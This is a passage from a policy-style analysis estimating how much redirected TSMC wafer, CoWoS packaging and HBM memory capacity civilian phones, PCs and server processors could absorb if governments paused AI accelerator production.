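These packages are very large. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two big GPU dies with eight HBM stacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, TSMC already mass-produces packages that hold up to 12 stacks and are 5.5 times the largest area a scanner can print at once (858 mm²). TSMC claims a yield above 98%.

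Civilian chips go through some of the same steps:

| Step | AI accelerator | Phone processor | PC processor | Server processor | Car chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test and sawing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Interposer or bridge | yes | rarely | some models | some models | rarely |
| HBM stacks | yes | no | no | very few | no |
| Substrate | very large | small, or a thin wiring layer | medium | large | small to medium |
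| Final test | very long | short | short | moderate | extra tests in heat and cold |

TSMC packages iPhone processors with a cheaper technique called InFO, which surrounds the die with resin and adds a thin wiring layer. The phone's DRAM usually sits in a second package on top. Most server processors consist of several dies mounted directly on a substrate.

A halt would free a good deal of tester time. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the generation before it, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

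Ordinary packaging could become scarce instead. If all the AI wafers on N3 went to phones, TSMC and its contractors would have to package another 600 to 800 million small chips a year. The earlier estimates allow one or two months for packaging and testing, but that assumes spare capacity, which may not exist in the first year of a large redirection.

### CoWoS capacity and its civilian uses

Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026 run from 106,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, probably mostly because some are averages for the year and others are year-end rates. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, describes a rise from 75,000–80,000 wafers a month to 120,000–130,000 by the end of 2026. Another report, also relayed by TrendForce, gives a total of about 1.3 million units for the year, which would average 108,000 a month if the units are wafers. That is close to the 106,000 given by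 Tom's Hardware, which therefore looks like an average for the year.

Packaging contractors add another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). That would bring the whole industry to 170,000 to 200,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. These are interposer wafers, so they cannot be added to the N3 and N5 wafers counted earlier.

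CoWoS packaging lines have no spare capacity at present. Wei said in TSMC's July call that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found it still short in September. Chiam and colleagues had thought in March that the shortage was easing and that processor wafers had become the main bottleneck. No public breakdown exists, but accelerators and the chips that work alongside them appear to take nearly all of the packaging capacity, so a halt in AI chip production would leave most of these lines without orders.

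Server processors are the most likely civilian use for advanced packaging lines, and Tom's Hardware names them among the products competing with GPUs for this packaging. If chip companies redesigned ten million server processors a year to sit on interposers of about 1,700 mm², twice the area that a scanner can print at once, they would need about 400,000 wafers, or less than a third of TSMC's 2026 packaging capacity. This figure is based on about 25 interposers per wafer, by the formula used earlier for dies. Ten million is a generous assumption, since most server processors work well without an interposer and new packages would take time to design. Governments might also refuse to let companies put HBM in these processors, because inspectors would use HBM to recognise accelerators.

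Other civilian uses are smaller. Apple joins two dies with a silicon interposer in its largest desktop processors, and some network switches and programmable chips use CoWoS. An interposer would make a phone chip more expensive and give the buyer little benefit, even if TSMC cut the price sharply.

Much of the capacity would therefore stand idle, or TSMC would have to adapt the machines to other kinds of packaging. It has some experience of this, since TrendForce reports that it has been moving equipment between lines to make more of the older CoWoS-S. Grinders, moulding machines and some bonders could probably also help package phone and computer chips. The specialised equipment for very large interposers has no obvious civilian use.

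Idle packaging lines would cost far less than idle fabs. TSMC is putting 70% to 80% of its 2026 capital budget into advanced processes and 10% to 20%, or $6 billion to $13 billion, into packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined. Only part of that smaller share is for CoWoS. Packaging equipment is cheaper because it does not include EUV scanners, which cost more than $150 million each. Losing CoWoS orders would hurt TSMC but would not stop it from redirecting its wafers.

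Governments would have to halt AI chip packaging at other suppliers as well as TSMC. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia used the contractor Amkor to package H200 accelerators for China, and that Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's EMIB packaging for some of their chips. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid expect EMIB-T capacity to be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028.

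### How HBM differs from ordinary DRAM

A memory maker processes an HBM wafer in much the same way as any other DRAM wafer. It builds millions of cells that each store a bit as electric charge, then adds the wiring. S&P Global (2026) notes that the same production lines make both. For example, SK hynix's HBM4 uses the company's existing 1b DRAM process, according to The Korea Herald's *SK hynix doubles down on HBM to cement unrivaled market lead*.

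HBM differs from ordinary DRAM in both its chip design and its later manufacturing steps. It has a much wider connection to the processor, and each die needs room for thousands of TSVs. Machines etch these holes, fill them with copper and grind the back of the wafer until the silicon is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. Other machines then stack eight or twelve of the dies on a base die, which manages the traffic between the memory and the processor. SK hynix joins the dies in its stacks with MR-MUF, which melts all the solder at once and then fills the gaps with resin.

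HBM therefore takes many wafers to produce. Its larger dies hold fewer bits for their area, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. If each of twelve layers had a 1% chance of ruining its stack, about 11% of the stacks would fail (1 − 0.99¹²). Speed requirements cause further losses. Chiam and colleagues report that memory makers struggle to reach the pin speeds Nvidia wants from HBM4 at acceptable yields.

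In a pause, nearly all of the wafer-processing capacity could return to ordinary DRAM. The etchers and plating machines for TSVs, the stacking equipment and the stack testers would mostly stand idle, though a few could make the stacked DRAM used in some very large server memory modules. Foundries could also redirect the small amount of logic capacity that now goes into base dies.

A line's DRAM generation affects how many bits it produces per wafer. SK hynix has been adding 1b capacity for HBM at its M15X fab in Cheongju while moving ordinary DRAM to the newer 1c process. A redirected 1b line could make existing 1b products immediately, but it would produce fewer bits per wafer than a 1c line.

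### How quickly memory makers could convert

A DRAM wafer spends about three months in the fab, and ordinary packaging and testing take perhaps another month or two. A company that already makes DDR5 (the current standard memory for computers and servers) on the same process should therefore get its first extra chips four to five months after it switches new wafers from HBM to DDR5. As with logic, it cannot turn half-finished HBM wafers into DDR5.

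Samsung provides the main precedent. *Samsung Considers Shifting Some HBM3 Production To General-Purpose DRAM* (Chee, 2025) relayed a Korean report that the company might move 30% to 40% of its HBM3 and HBM3E capacity to DDR5, phone memory and graphics memory, up to 80,000 wafers a month. *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules for higher profits* (Han and Kuo) described the move as already decided and gave the same number of wafers. If 80,000 wafers were 30% to 40% of the total, Samsung would have been using 200,000 to 270,000 a month for HBM3 and HBM3E alone. That seems high, so the 80,000 is best treated as an upper limit.

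SK hynix made a similar choice in 2026. 聯合新聞網, citing Chosun Biz, reported in June that the company was delaying the conversion of some HBM3E lines to HBM4 to serve the ordinary DRAM market. A month later, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* that both companies were putting their flexible capacity into DDR5 and other conventional memory while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised. No company has yet switched all its HBM capacity to conventional memory. But memory makers treat how they divide wafers between the two as a commercial decision, and TrendForce (2026) expects that decision to influence even how many layers Nvidia gets in its HBM stacks.

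Converting a line from another kind of memory to DRAM takes much longer than returning one from HBM to DDR5, which doesn't need the same refit. Wang and Chen, in *Samsung reportedly converts NAND lines to DRAM*, reported that in November 2025 Samsung was preparing to convert some of its lines for NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives. Chen (2026), in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*, reported that by the end of July 2026 Samsung had shut an old NAND fab at Hwaseong and moved the equipment out, and that it expected about 15% more general-purpose DRAM capacity by the end of the year. On that schedule, the conversion would take more than a year from preparation to full effect.

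Assembly might delay some of the DDR5. Samsung has been moving ordinary memory work out of its packaging plants at Cheonan and Onyang to make room for HBM, according to TechRadar's *Samsung could follow Micron by outsourcing DDR5 and SSD production* (2026). One contractor, SFA Semicon, is moving DDR5 testing and assembly machines from Onyang to the Philippines in November 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. Memory makers would need such contractors to expand further. The work is fairly simple, since a DDR5 module is a circuit board with packaged chips soldered onto it.

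### How much ordinary DRAM the HBM wafers would yield

Chiam and colleagues study the opposite shift, from consumer devices to AI, but their figures can be used to estimate HBM's share of DRAM demand. They calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would release 27.69 billion gigabits (Gb) of DRAM in 2026, equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand. These figures imply that total DRAM demand is about 396 billion Gb and HBM demand about 35 billion Gb, or 9% of the total.

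They also estimate that an HBM bit takes roughly three times as much wafer area as an ordinary bit. So:

extra ordinary DRAM ≈ HBM bits × area ratio = 35 billion Gb × 3 = 105 billion Gb

That is a little over a quarter of total 2026 demand. The share would be 35% at a ratio of four, which Chiam and colleagues think HBM4 could approach.

TrendForce's estimates allow a check from the supply side. They cover HBM's share of the wafers that the three largest DRAM makers start at the end of each year, and its share of the bits those makers supply. If HBM takes a share w of the wafers and supplies a share b of the bits, the remaining 1 − w of the wafers yield the other 1 − b of the bits as ordinary DRAM. Switching the HBM wafers to ordinary DRAM would therefore add ordinary bits equal to w(1 − b)/(1 − w) of current total bit output.

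| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of wafers, at year-end | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Implied wafer area per HBM bit, ordinary bit = 1 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Extra ordinary DRAM, as a share of total output | 20% | 26% | 37% |

The 2026 result is almost the same as the one from Chiam and colleagues' figures. It is slightly too high if the bits are a full-year total, because HBM's share of wafers was lower at the start of the year. Averaging the 2025 and 2026 year-end shares gives 23%. Because of the rise in 2027, a later pause would release considerably more memory.

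In an older and lower estimate, TrendForce (2025), citing Commercial Times, expected AI to use the equivalent of nearly 20% of world DRAM output in 2026, counting each gigabyte of HBM as four of standard DRAM. It put world capacity that year at 40 exabytes, while figures from Chiam and colleagues imply about 50. A reasonable range for AI's share in 2026 is therefore 20% to 26%.

These calculations assume that converted wafers yield as many ordinary bits as existing lines do, that there is enough packaging, and that HBM production stops completely. A cap that let AI companies replace worn-out accelerators would free less capacity. The first estimate starts from demand, so unmet orders could distort it. SK hynix's customers want more than twice the HBM it can supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). But the first estimate agrees with TrendForce's figures, which are based on actual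 wafers and supply, and this suggests that any distortion is small.

### Why redirected processors need this memory

When memory runs short, phones and PCs become more expensive, so people buy fewer of them and their makers need fewer processors. Pant (2026), in *Forecast*, a Gartner study of the DRAM market, expects supply to fall 6.3% short in 2026 and the current shortage to eliminate 7% of the memory demand from phones and PCs.

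If governments redirected N3 wafers to phones and left memory production unchanged, the extra 600 to 800 million phone processors would need 58 to 77 billion Gb of DRAM, assuming 12 gigabytes per phone. That is 15% to 19% of all 2026 DRAM demand, and DRAM is already in short supply. Phone makers would probably never order most of the processors, which would otherwise sit in warehouses.

Redirecting the HBM wafers as well would provide about 105 billion Gb. That would supply all of those phones and leave 28 to 47 billion Gb, enough to cover Gartner's shortfall of roughly 25 billion. If half of the N5 wafers also went to phones, the extra processors would need another 43 to 55 billion Gb, and the HBM wafers alone would probably not provide enough memory.

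However, AI servers also contain a lot of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia's Vera host processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor. Nvidia pairs each Vera with two Rubin GPUs, which were originally specified to have 288 gigabytes of HBM each. HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, so the two GPUs' HBM takes as much wafer capacity as 1,728 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Cancelling a Rubin system would therefore free almost as much capacity from Vera's memory as from the HBM. Vera uses the kind of low-power DRAM found in phones, so much of this capacity would need little change.

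The timing also suits redirection, since extra DDR5 could arrive in four to five months and extra chips of an existing N3 design in four to ten. But TSMC does not make DRAM or control the companies that do. If a halt covered accelerators but not HBM, the memory makers might keep building HBM stacks to stockpile, hoping the pause would end early. Governments would therefore need to stop production of both at about the same time.

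### Profit margins on the two kinds of memory

Until recently, memory makers would have lost a lot of money by giving up HBM. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports TrendForce's analysis that HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, and should cost one to two times as much by the end of 2026. An HBM bit needs about three times the wafer area of a DDR5 bit, so a wafer of DDR5 brings in more revenue when HBM costs less than about three times as much per bit.

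Chiam and colleagues found in March that DDR margins had approached or passed those on contracted HBM. According to 聯合新聞網, SK hynix's operating margin in the first quarter was more than 15 percentage points higher on ordinary DRAM than on HBM.

That advantage is likely to shrink. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*, reports that SK hynix has settled its HBM prices for 2027 and that its finance chief expects the difference in profitability to narrow significantly. The extra DRAM from a pause would also lower the price of ordinary memory.

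Even so, a memory maker that could no longer sell HBM would have to choose between making ordinary DRAM and leaving the line idle. SK hynix's operating margin across all its products was 80% in the third quarter of 2026, so its costs were about a fifth of its revenue. If the ratio is similar for ordinary DRAM, the price could fall by more than half and still cover the cost of making it.

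## Demand from smartphones and personal computers

Phones and personal computers could probably take between 100,000 and 500,000 redirected wafers in the first year of a pause, and 350,000 to 950,000 a year by the third. AI uses about a million N3 wafers a year, and perhaps two million with N5 included, so these markets alone could not fill the fabs. Phone and PC sales are falling sharply in 2026 because AI data centres have bought so much of the world's memory. A pause would relieve that shortage, but most of the restored phone sales would be of cheap models that do not use leading-edge processors.

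### How many phones a million wafers would supply

A wafer holds about 640 phone processors of 100 mm² each. If 80% of them work, each wafer yields about 510 good processors, and a million wafers yield about half a billion. Two million wafers would yield about a billion, nearly one for every phone the world will buy in 2026.

Published yields suggest a slightly higher output. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study of Apple's chip orders, puts the yield of a 150 mm² die on N3 above 80%. The yield formula used earlier then gives fewer than 0.15 defects per square centimetre, so at least 86% of 100 mm² dies should work, or about 550 per wafer. But some Android flagship processors are larger than 100 mm². At 125 mm², the same defect rate gives about 420 good dies per wafer, so 510 is a reasonable middle figure.

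Chiam and colleagues expect phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, enough to make about 220 million processors, or one for a fifth of the year's phones. That share is plausible, though there seems to be no published count of phones by node. Apple will ship about 254 million iPhones in 2026, and most of its current models use N3. Its newest models use N2, which leaves some of the N3 processors for Android flagships.

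Another million wafers would raise the total to about 730 million N3 processors a year. To use them all, phone makers would have to put N3 processors in two-thirds of the phones they sell, including many that cost $200 or $300.

### Phone and PC sales in 2026

At the end of 2025, the research firm IDC expected phone sales to fall by 0.9% in 2026, after earlier forecasting growth of 1.2%, according to The New Indian Express' *Component shortage, product delays to dent smartphone industry growth in 2026*. By August 2026, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) expected a fall of 16.7%, the steepest annual fall on record, in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*.

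IDC's December forecast is slightly better for 2026 but worse for 2027. The figures in the table come from Mediasat's *IDC прогнозирует рост средней цены смартфона в 2027 году до 682 долларов* (2026) and Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). The 2025 price, the 2025 PC total and the 2026 iPhone total were worked back from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
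|---|---|---|---|
| All phones | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| iPhones | over 247 million | 254 million | 247 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Personal computers | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

IDC expects phone shipments to grow by only 3.1% in 2028. Counterpoint, a rival firm, is less pessimistic about 2027, forecasting a 6% fall, and expects 6% growth in 2028. But it does not expect sales to regain their 2025 level by 2030, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计 2027 年全球智能手机出货再降 6%，2028 年迎来首次反弹*.

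IDC counted 255.3 million smartphones shipped in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier, and said that memory costs had risen by about 350% over the year, according to IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026). Counterpoint put the fall at 20%. IDC attributes the memory shortage to AI, since contracts and orders for data centres now take about half of the world's memory capacity.

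### Saturation or a shortage of memory

Chiam and colleagues call the phone and PC markets "very much saturated", with little room to sell more devices or put more silicon in each. If they are right, TSMC could not sell most of the redirected wafers to these markets even after memory became cheap again. IDC's forecasts from before the worst of the crisis support this view. Growth of 1.2% would have meant about 15 million more phones, which would have needed only 30,000 N3 wafers even if all the phones had N3 processors.

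The alternative explanation is that people still want new phones but will not pay the higher prices. The results by manufacturer fit this well. Memory accounts for a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone, and third-quarter shipments fell most at the companies that sell many cheap phones. They fell by 29% at Xiaomi, 32% at vivo and 35% at OPPO, but by only 6% at Samsung and 4% at Apple.

Shilpi Jain, an analyst at Counterpoint, says owners are keeping their phones longer than her firm estimated and increasingly considering refurbished ones, according to The Indian Express' *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years* (2026). Counterpoint expects some of these postponed purchases to happen in 2028.

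A pause would probably bring the recovery forward. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, partly because memory makers will give new capacity to AI and servers first. If governments halted production of HBM as well as accelerators, that priority would largely disappear, and extra DRAM could start to arrive within five months. But unsold stock might delay new orders for processors. IT-Online quotes IDC's warning that some phone makers have raised production because they expect tighter supplies in 2027, and could be left with phones they cannot sell.

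The memory shortage therefore explains most of the fall in phone sales, but ending it would do little to fill N3 because the missing phones are mostly cheap ones. IDC expects annual shipments of phones under $200 to fall by 353 million between 2025 and 2027, more than the fall in the whole market, while shipments above $200 rise slightly. Part of that rise is only inflation, since a phone that cost $180 in 2025 may cost $220 in 2027 without a better processor. Even so, most phones under $200 use processors made on N6 or older lines, so selling more of them would fill those lines rather than N3.

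Postponed purchases of better phones would add more demand. On IDC's figures, people will buy almost 500 million fewer phones over 2026 and 2027 than if sales had stayed at their 2025 level. If people later made a fifth of these purchases and chose phones with N3 processors, the phones would require a one-time total of about 200,000 wafers. A fifth is a generous estimate because many of the lost sales are of cheap phones.

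### Apple's unfilled orders

Redirection could most quickly satisfy orders that TSMC cannot fill because AI customers have taken the capacity. The best evidence of such orders comes from Apple. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, said in January that the company could not get enough 3-nanometre chips for the iPhone (Fortune, 2026). In July he expected the shortage to affect the iPhone, iPad and Mac much more in the following quarter (MacRumors, *Apple Warns of Growing Supply Constraints for iPhone, iPad, and Mac*, 2026).

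Cook said, without blaming TSMC, that iPhones and Macs had sold better than Apple expected and that the supply chain was less flexible than usual. Demand for AI chips has probably caused much of that inflexibility. MacRumors noted in April that the A19 processors were a bottleneck because TSMC uses the same process for AI chips. Because TSMC's N3 capacity was full, Apple could not simply order more processors after underestimating its sales.

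Apple has not said how many devices it could not make. Mint's *Apple warns iPhone, Mac sales may slow amid supply crunch* (2026) reported that Apple expected growth in iPhone revenue to slow from 22% to a "mid-teens" percentage. If a lack of processors caused the whole slowdown, Apple would be unable to make perhaps 7% of its iPhones. Even 10% would be only 25 million phones a year, which would require 50,000 wafers.

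The Mac shortage could add to this. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Intel would earn $630 million, at $18,000 a wafer, if Apple gave it a fifth of the wafer orders for base M-series chips, the standard processors in Macs and many iPads. That implies 35,000 wafers for Intel and 175,000 for all base M-series chips. If Apple needed 20% more of these chips, its unfilled orders for phones and computers would total about 85,000 wafers a year. Since Apple already has the designs, TSMC could deliver the first extra chips in four to ten months.

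The true number may be lower for two reasons. First, Apple's revenue has grown faster than its need for chips. Third-quarter iPhone revenue rose 17% even though IDC counted 4% fewer iPhones. (Apple also moved the basic iPhone 18 to 2027, which lowered the count.) Second, Liu (2026), in *Apple's results mask uncertain demand as supply constraints ease*, cites supply-chain sources who say Apple is less confident about how many devices it will sell than its results suggest.

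Android phone makers probably have fewer unfilled orders for processors, since they have been cutting production for lack of affordable memory. Smaller chip companies may have some unfilled orders. Maruccia, in *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only*, reports that many firms cannot get any advanced capacity. But those firms would need to prepare a design for N3 before they could use the capacity.

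### The move to N2

Phone-chip companies are also responding to the shortage by moving their flagship processors from the 3-nanometre process (N3) to the 2-nanometre process (N2). Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*, reports that they are making this move in 2026 more to avoid the heavily booked N3 than to improve performance. Apple already uses N2 in the iPhone 18 Pro and its folding phone, the iPhone Duo.

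Chen (2026), in *Apple says 2nm transition is easing its advanced-node chip constraints*, reports that Apple said in November that leading-edge capacity had been its main constraint in the quarter to 26 September, but that the problem was easing as more of its products moved to N2, TSMC's 2nm process. Xataka's *Apple encuentra en los 2 nm una salida a sus problemas* cites leaks that put N2's yield near 90%, up from about 60% in March 2025. It adds that Apple still expects shortages of Macs and iPads at the end of 2026, but now because of limited memory supply.

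Some of the unfilled N3 orders have therefore already gone. But the move to N2 will take time, because N2 is short of capacity too. Liu (2026), in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*, expects companies to divide their phone processors between nodes through 2027. In a pause before then, TSMC could still use some of its N3 lines to make current phone designs.

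A pause would also free N2 capacity by removing orders for AI chips that use it. Phone makers that had kept some flagships on N3 because they couldn't get enough N2 wafers could then move them to N2. This would leave TSMC's N2 lines fuller but its N3 lines emptier, unless it priced N3 low enough to keep those customers.

The A14 node, due in 2028, may suit phones better than its predecessors. Kundojjala and colleagues expect phone makers to skip the high-performance A16 process, and Apple to take 67% of A14, compared with 48% of the N2 family. But phone orders for A14 would not use capacity on the older lines.

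### Cheaper phones on newer nodes

The largest potential source of orders is the middle of the phone market. Of the 1.09 billion phones sold in 2026, about 285 million cost less than $200 and about 220 million have N3 processors. That leaves about 585 million, a few of which already use N2. If half of these use N6 or an older process, moving that half to N3 or N5 would take almost 600,000 wafers a year.

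Phones that already use N5-family chips would add little to leading-edge demand. If a phone maker replaced an N4 processor with an N3 one, it would use a wafer on N3 but leave one unused on N4, when the pause had already emptied many N5 lines. Only phones moving from N6 and older nodes would raise total leading-edge demand, and TSMC or another foundry would then need new customers for the older lines.

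The quickest way to move a mid-range phone to N3 is to give it last year's flagship processor, which is already in production. Apple does something similar when it keeps an old iPhone on sale. Android phone makers would have to redesign their phones around a different chip, which is easier than redesigning the current chip for N3. They might manage this for 25 to 75 million phones in the first year, using 50,000 to 150,000 wafers.

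Newly ported mid-range chips would be ready 22 to 37 months after companies began work. By the third year they might bring the total to 100 to 200 million phones, or 200,000 to 400,000 wafers, a year. These numbers are guesses, since there has been no pause or comparable glut to show how fast phone makers would respond.

N3 chips would be too expensive for phones that sell for under $100. If an N3 wafer cost $18,000, the figure that Kundojjala and colleagues use for Intel's comparable process, each working phone die would cost about $35 before packaging and the chip company's profit. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones priced under $100 in 2025, according to Popal and colleagues, but shipments fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. Cheaper memory could restore much of this market without creating orders for N3.

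### Faster replacement and larger chips

TSMC could also sell more wafers to the present market if people replaced their phones sooner. If owners of N3 phones bought a new one every three and a half years instead of every four, chip companies would need 14% more N3 processors, which would take about 60,000 more wafers a year. Phone prices would have to fall a lot for this to happen, since owners are keeping their phones longer.

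Larger chips would have a bigger effect. Enlarging the die from 100 mm² to 120 mm² lowers the number that fit on a wafer from 640 to 528 and reduces the yield, so phone makers would need 25% more wafers for the same number of phones. If every N3 phone processor grew by that much, TSMC would use about 110,000 more wafers a year. Designers could use the extra space for graphics or for running AI models on the phone itself.

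Chip designers normally try to keep the die small, because a larger one costs more and may use more power. They would enlarge it only if they expected wafers to stay cheap for several years. A new design would take at least as long to reach customers as a ported one, so larger chips could not add much to wafer demand before the third year.

### PC processors and graphics chips

A PC processor uses more silicon than a phone processor, but the world buys only about a quarter as many PCs as phones. Kundojjala and colleagues put base M-series chips at 150 to 170 mm². A wafer holds about 390 dies of 160 mm², of which about 310 should work. A million wafers would therefore make about 310 million PC processors, more than the number of PCs sold in any year in the table.

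If every PC sold in 2026 had one of these chips, making them would take about 820,000 wafers. Under IDC's forecast for 2027, that would fall to about 730,000. The additional demand for TSMC would be far smaller, because Intel makes many PC processors in its own factories and other PCs already use TSMC chips.

If another quarter of PCs switched to N3 processors, they would use about 200,000 wafers a year. AMD is an obvious customer, but it would have to port many of its current laptop and desktop processors from N4, which would leave N4 capacity empty. Intel could order more chips from its existing N3B designs fairly quickly, though it would then make fewer chips itself. Existing designs might take up to 50,000 extra wafers in the first year, and new ones might bring the total to 100,000 to 200,000 by the third.

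Consumer graphics chips are larger, and the current Nvidia generation uses the N5 family, where a pause would also free capacity. If PC makers and card makers buy 60 million chips a year, with an average die of 250 mm², the present market uses about 360,000 wafers a year, since a wafer yields about 165 fully working dies of that size. A 25% increase in sales would add 90,000 wafers. The designs exist, so TSMC could deliver the chips within a year, but the cards also need their own type of DRAM. Governments would have to decide whether to allow the most powerful cards, which can run AI models.

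### How much of the surplus these markets could take

The estimates can be added up by year. The lower figures apply if most buyers respond weakly, and the upper figures apply if memory quickly becomes cheap and phone makers adopt better processors.

| Extra wafers a year | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's unfilled orders | 50,000–100,000 | 50,000–100,000 |
| Mid-range phones moving to newer nodes | 50,000–150,000 | 200,000–400,000 |
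| Postponed phone purchases | 0–100,000 | mostly over |
| Faster replacement and larger phone chips | little or none | 0–170,000 |
| PC processors | 0–50,000 | 100,000–200,000 |
| Consumer graphics chips | 0–90,000 | 0–90,000 |
| **Total** | **100,000–490,000** | **350,000–960,000** |

If a pause freed two million wafers a year across N3 and N5, the smartphone and PC markets would take between 5% and 25% of them in the first year. By the third year, they might take between about 17% and 50%.

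## Demand from server processors, and which count as civilian

Server processors could use about 20,000 to 230,000 extra wafers a year if a pause stopped only frontier training. If the pause also stopped data-centre growth, the change would be somewhere between a fall of 55,000 wafers and a rise of 60,000, because AI accounts for much of the current boom in these chips. Server processors are fairly safe to make because a wafer of them has about 3% of the AI computing power of a wafer of accelerators, compared with about 40% for a wafer of gaming graphics chips.

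### The market in late 2026

AMD and Intel shipped 8.13 million server processors in the third quarter of 2026, or 32.5 million at an annual rate, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year* (2026). Both companies use the x86 instruction set, while most other server processors use Arm's, including those that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design for their own data centres. WhatPSU's *AMD Achieves Record Server CPU Market Share in Q1 2026* cites the research firm Mercury's estimate that Arm chips made up 17.7% of server processor units in the first quarter. If that share has held, the whole market is about 40 million processors a year.

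Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reports Mercury's finding that x86 server shipments grew by more than 20% in a year. Intel had 64.5% of those shipments and AMD had 35.5%. AMD's share rises to 46.8% if the comparison includes only Intel's main Xeon SP line, according to TechRadar's *Intel claims CPU top spot for the first time*. These figures imply that AMD sells about 11.5 million server processors a year, while Intel sells about 13 million Xeon SPs and 8 million smaller chips. The split is approximate because, as TechRadar cautions, the unit totals and the shares come from firms that use different definitions.

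TSMC makes most of the chips that compete with Intel's:

| Server processor | Manufacturer | Process for the processor cores |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Turin (fifth-generation EPYC) | TSMC | N4P, or N3E in the versions with the most cores |
| AMD Venice (sixth-generation EPYC) | TSMC | N2 |
| Nvidia Vera | TSMC | N3P |
| Amazon Graviton5, Microsoft Cobalt 200 | TSMC | N3 |
| Intel Granite Rapids (Xeon 6) | Intel | Intel 3 |
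| Intel Clearwater Forest (Xeon 6+) | Intel | Intel 18A |

Buyers want more of these processors than either manufacturer can supply. In the spring they were waiting up to six months for Intel server chips and 8 to 12 weeks for AMD's, compared with one or two weeks before the AI boom, according to TechSpot's *CPU prices jump 20% since March*. Fusion Worldwide's *Server CPU Shortage 2026* claims that Intel's distributors were filling only about 40% of their yearly backlog. But Fusion sells scarce components, so it has an interest in making buyers anxious.

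Intel is moving capacity from PC chips to server chips (Tom's Hardware, *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs*). It will convert lines in Oregon that it had meant for laptop processors, but expects no output from them before the second half of 2027. It is also short of the substrates it mounts its processors on, and expects about 40% more substrate capacity in that same half-year. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, adds that an explosion closed an Intel factory in Israel in October and will reduce shipments of older server chips.

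Revenue has grown much faster than unit sales. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled in a year, but Mercury's market-share figures imply that AMD shipped only about 50% more server processors. Intel's data-centre revenue rose by 78%, while its server shipments rose by perhaps 7%. Higher prices explain part of the difference, and so do processors with more cores, which use more silicon. A revenue forecast therefore overstates the growth in the number of wafers needed.

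### Wafers per million processors

AMD's Turin is a convenient example because its die areas are public. AMD builds it from identical eight-core dies of 70.6 mm² each, made on N4P, a member of the N5 family. AMD uses an older process for the die that connects them to memory, so that die takes up no leading-edge capacity.

The formula used earlier gives about 920 of the small dies per wafer, of which about 860 should work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The largest Turin of this type has 128 cores and needs 16 dies, so one wafer supplies 54 processors and a million processors need 18,600 wafers. A million 64-core processors need half as many wafers.

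The rest of this section assumes 12 dies per processor, or about 14,000 wafers per million processors. Twelve dies may be high for the whole market, but AMD sells many of the larger versions. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* reports that AMD earned 46.2% of x86 server revenue in the first quarter on a third of the units sold.

At that rate, making all 40 million of the world's server processors on leading-edge nodes would take about 550,000 wafers a year, roughly half of what AI uses on N3 alone. AMD and the Arm designers already account for about 260,000 of these wafers. Even if TSMC took over all of Intel's server orders, it would need only about 290,000 more wafers a year.

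TSMC already makes Turin on both N4P and N3E, so it could start quickly, and extra chips could arrive within the four to ten months estimated earlier for an existing design. Buyers would prefer Venice, which AMD began shipping in the third quarter, and the pause would also free some N2 capacity for it.

Memory could be a tighter limit than wafers. According to Techzine, AMD warns that memory suppliers are struggling to keep up with demand, which could slow the growth of processor shipments. If each server processor comes with 512 gigabytes of DRAM, the processors from one wafer need about 37,000 gigabytes, six times as much as a wafer's worth of phone processors. An extra 16 million server processors would use about 65 billion gigabits, more than 60% of what the redirected HBM lines could supply, and phones would compete for the same memory.

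### How much of the demand comes from AI

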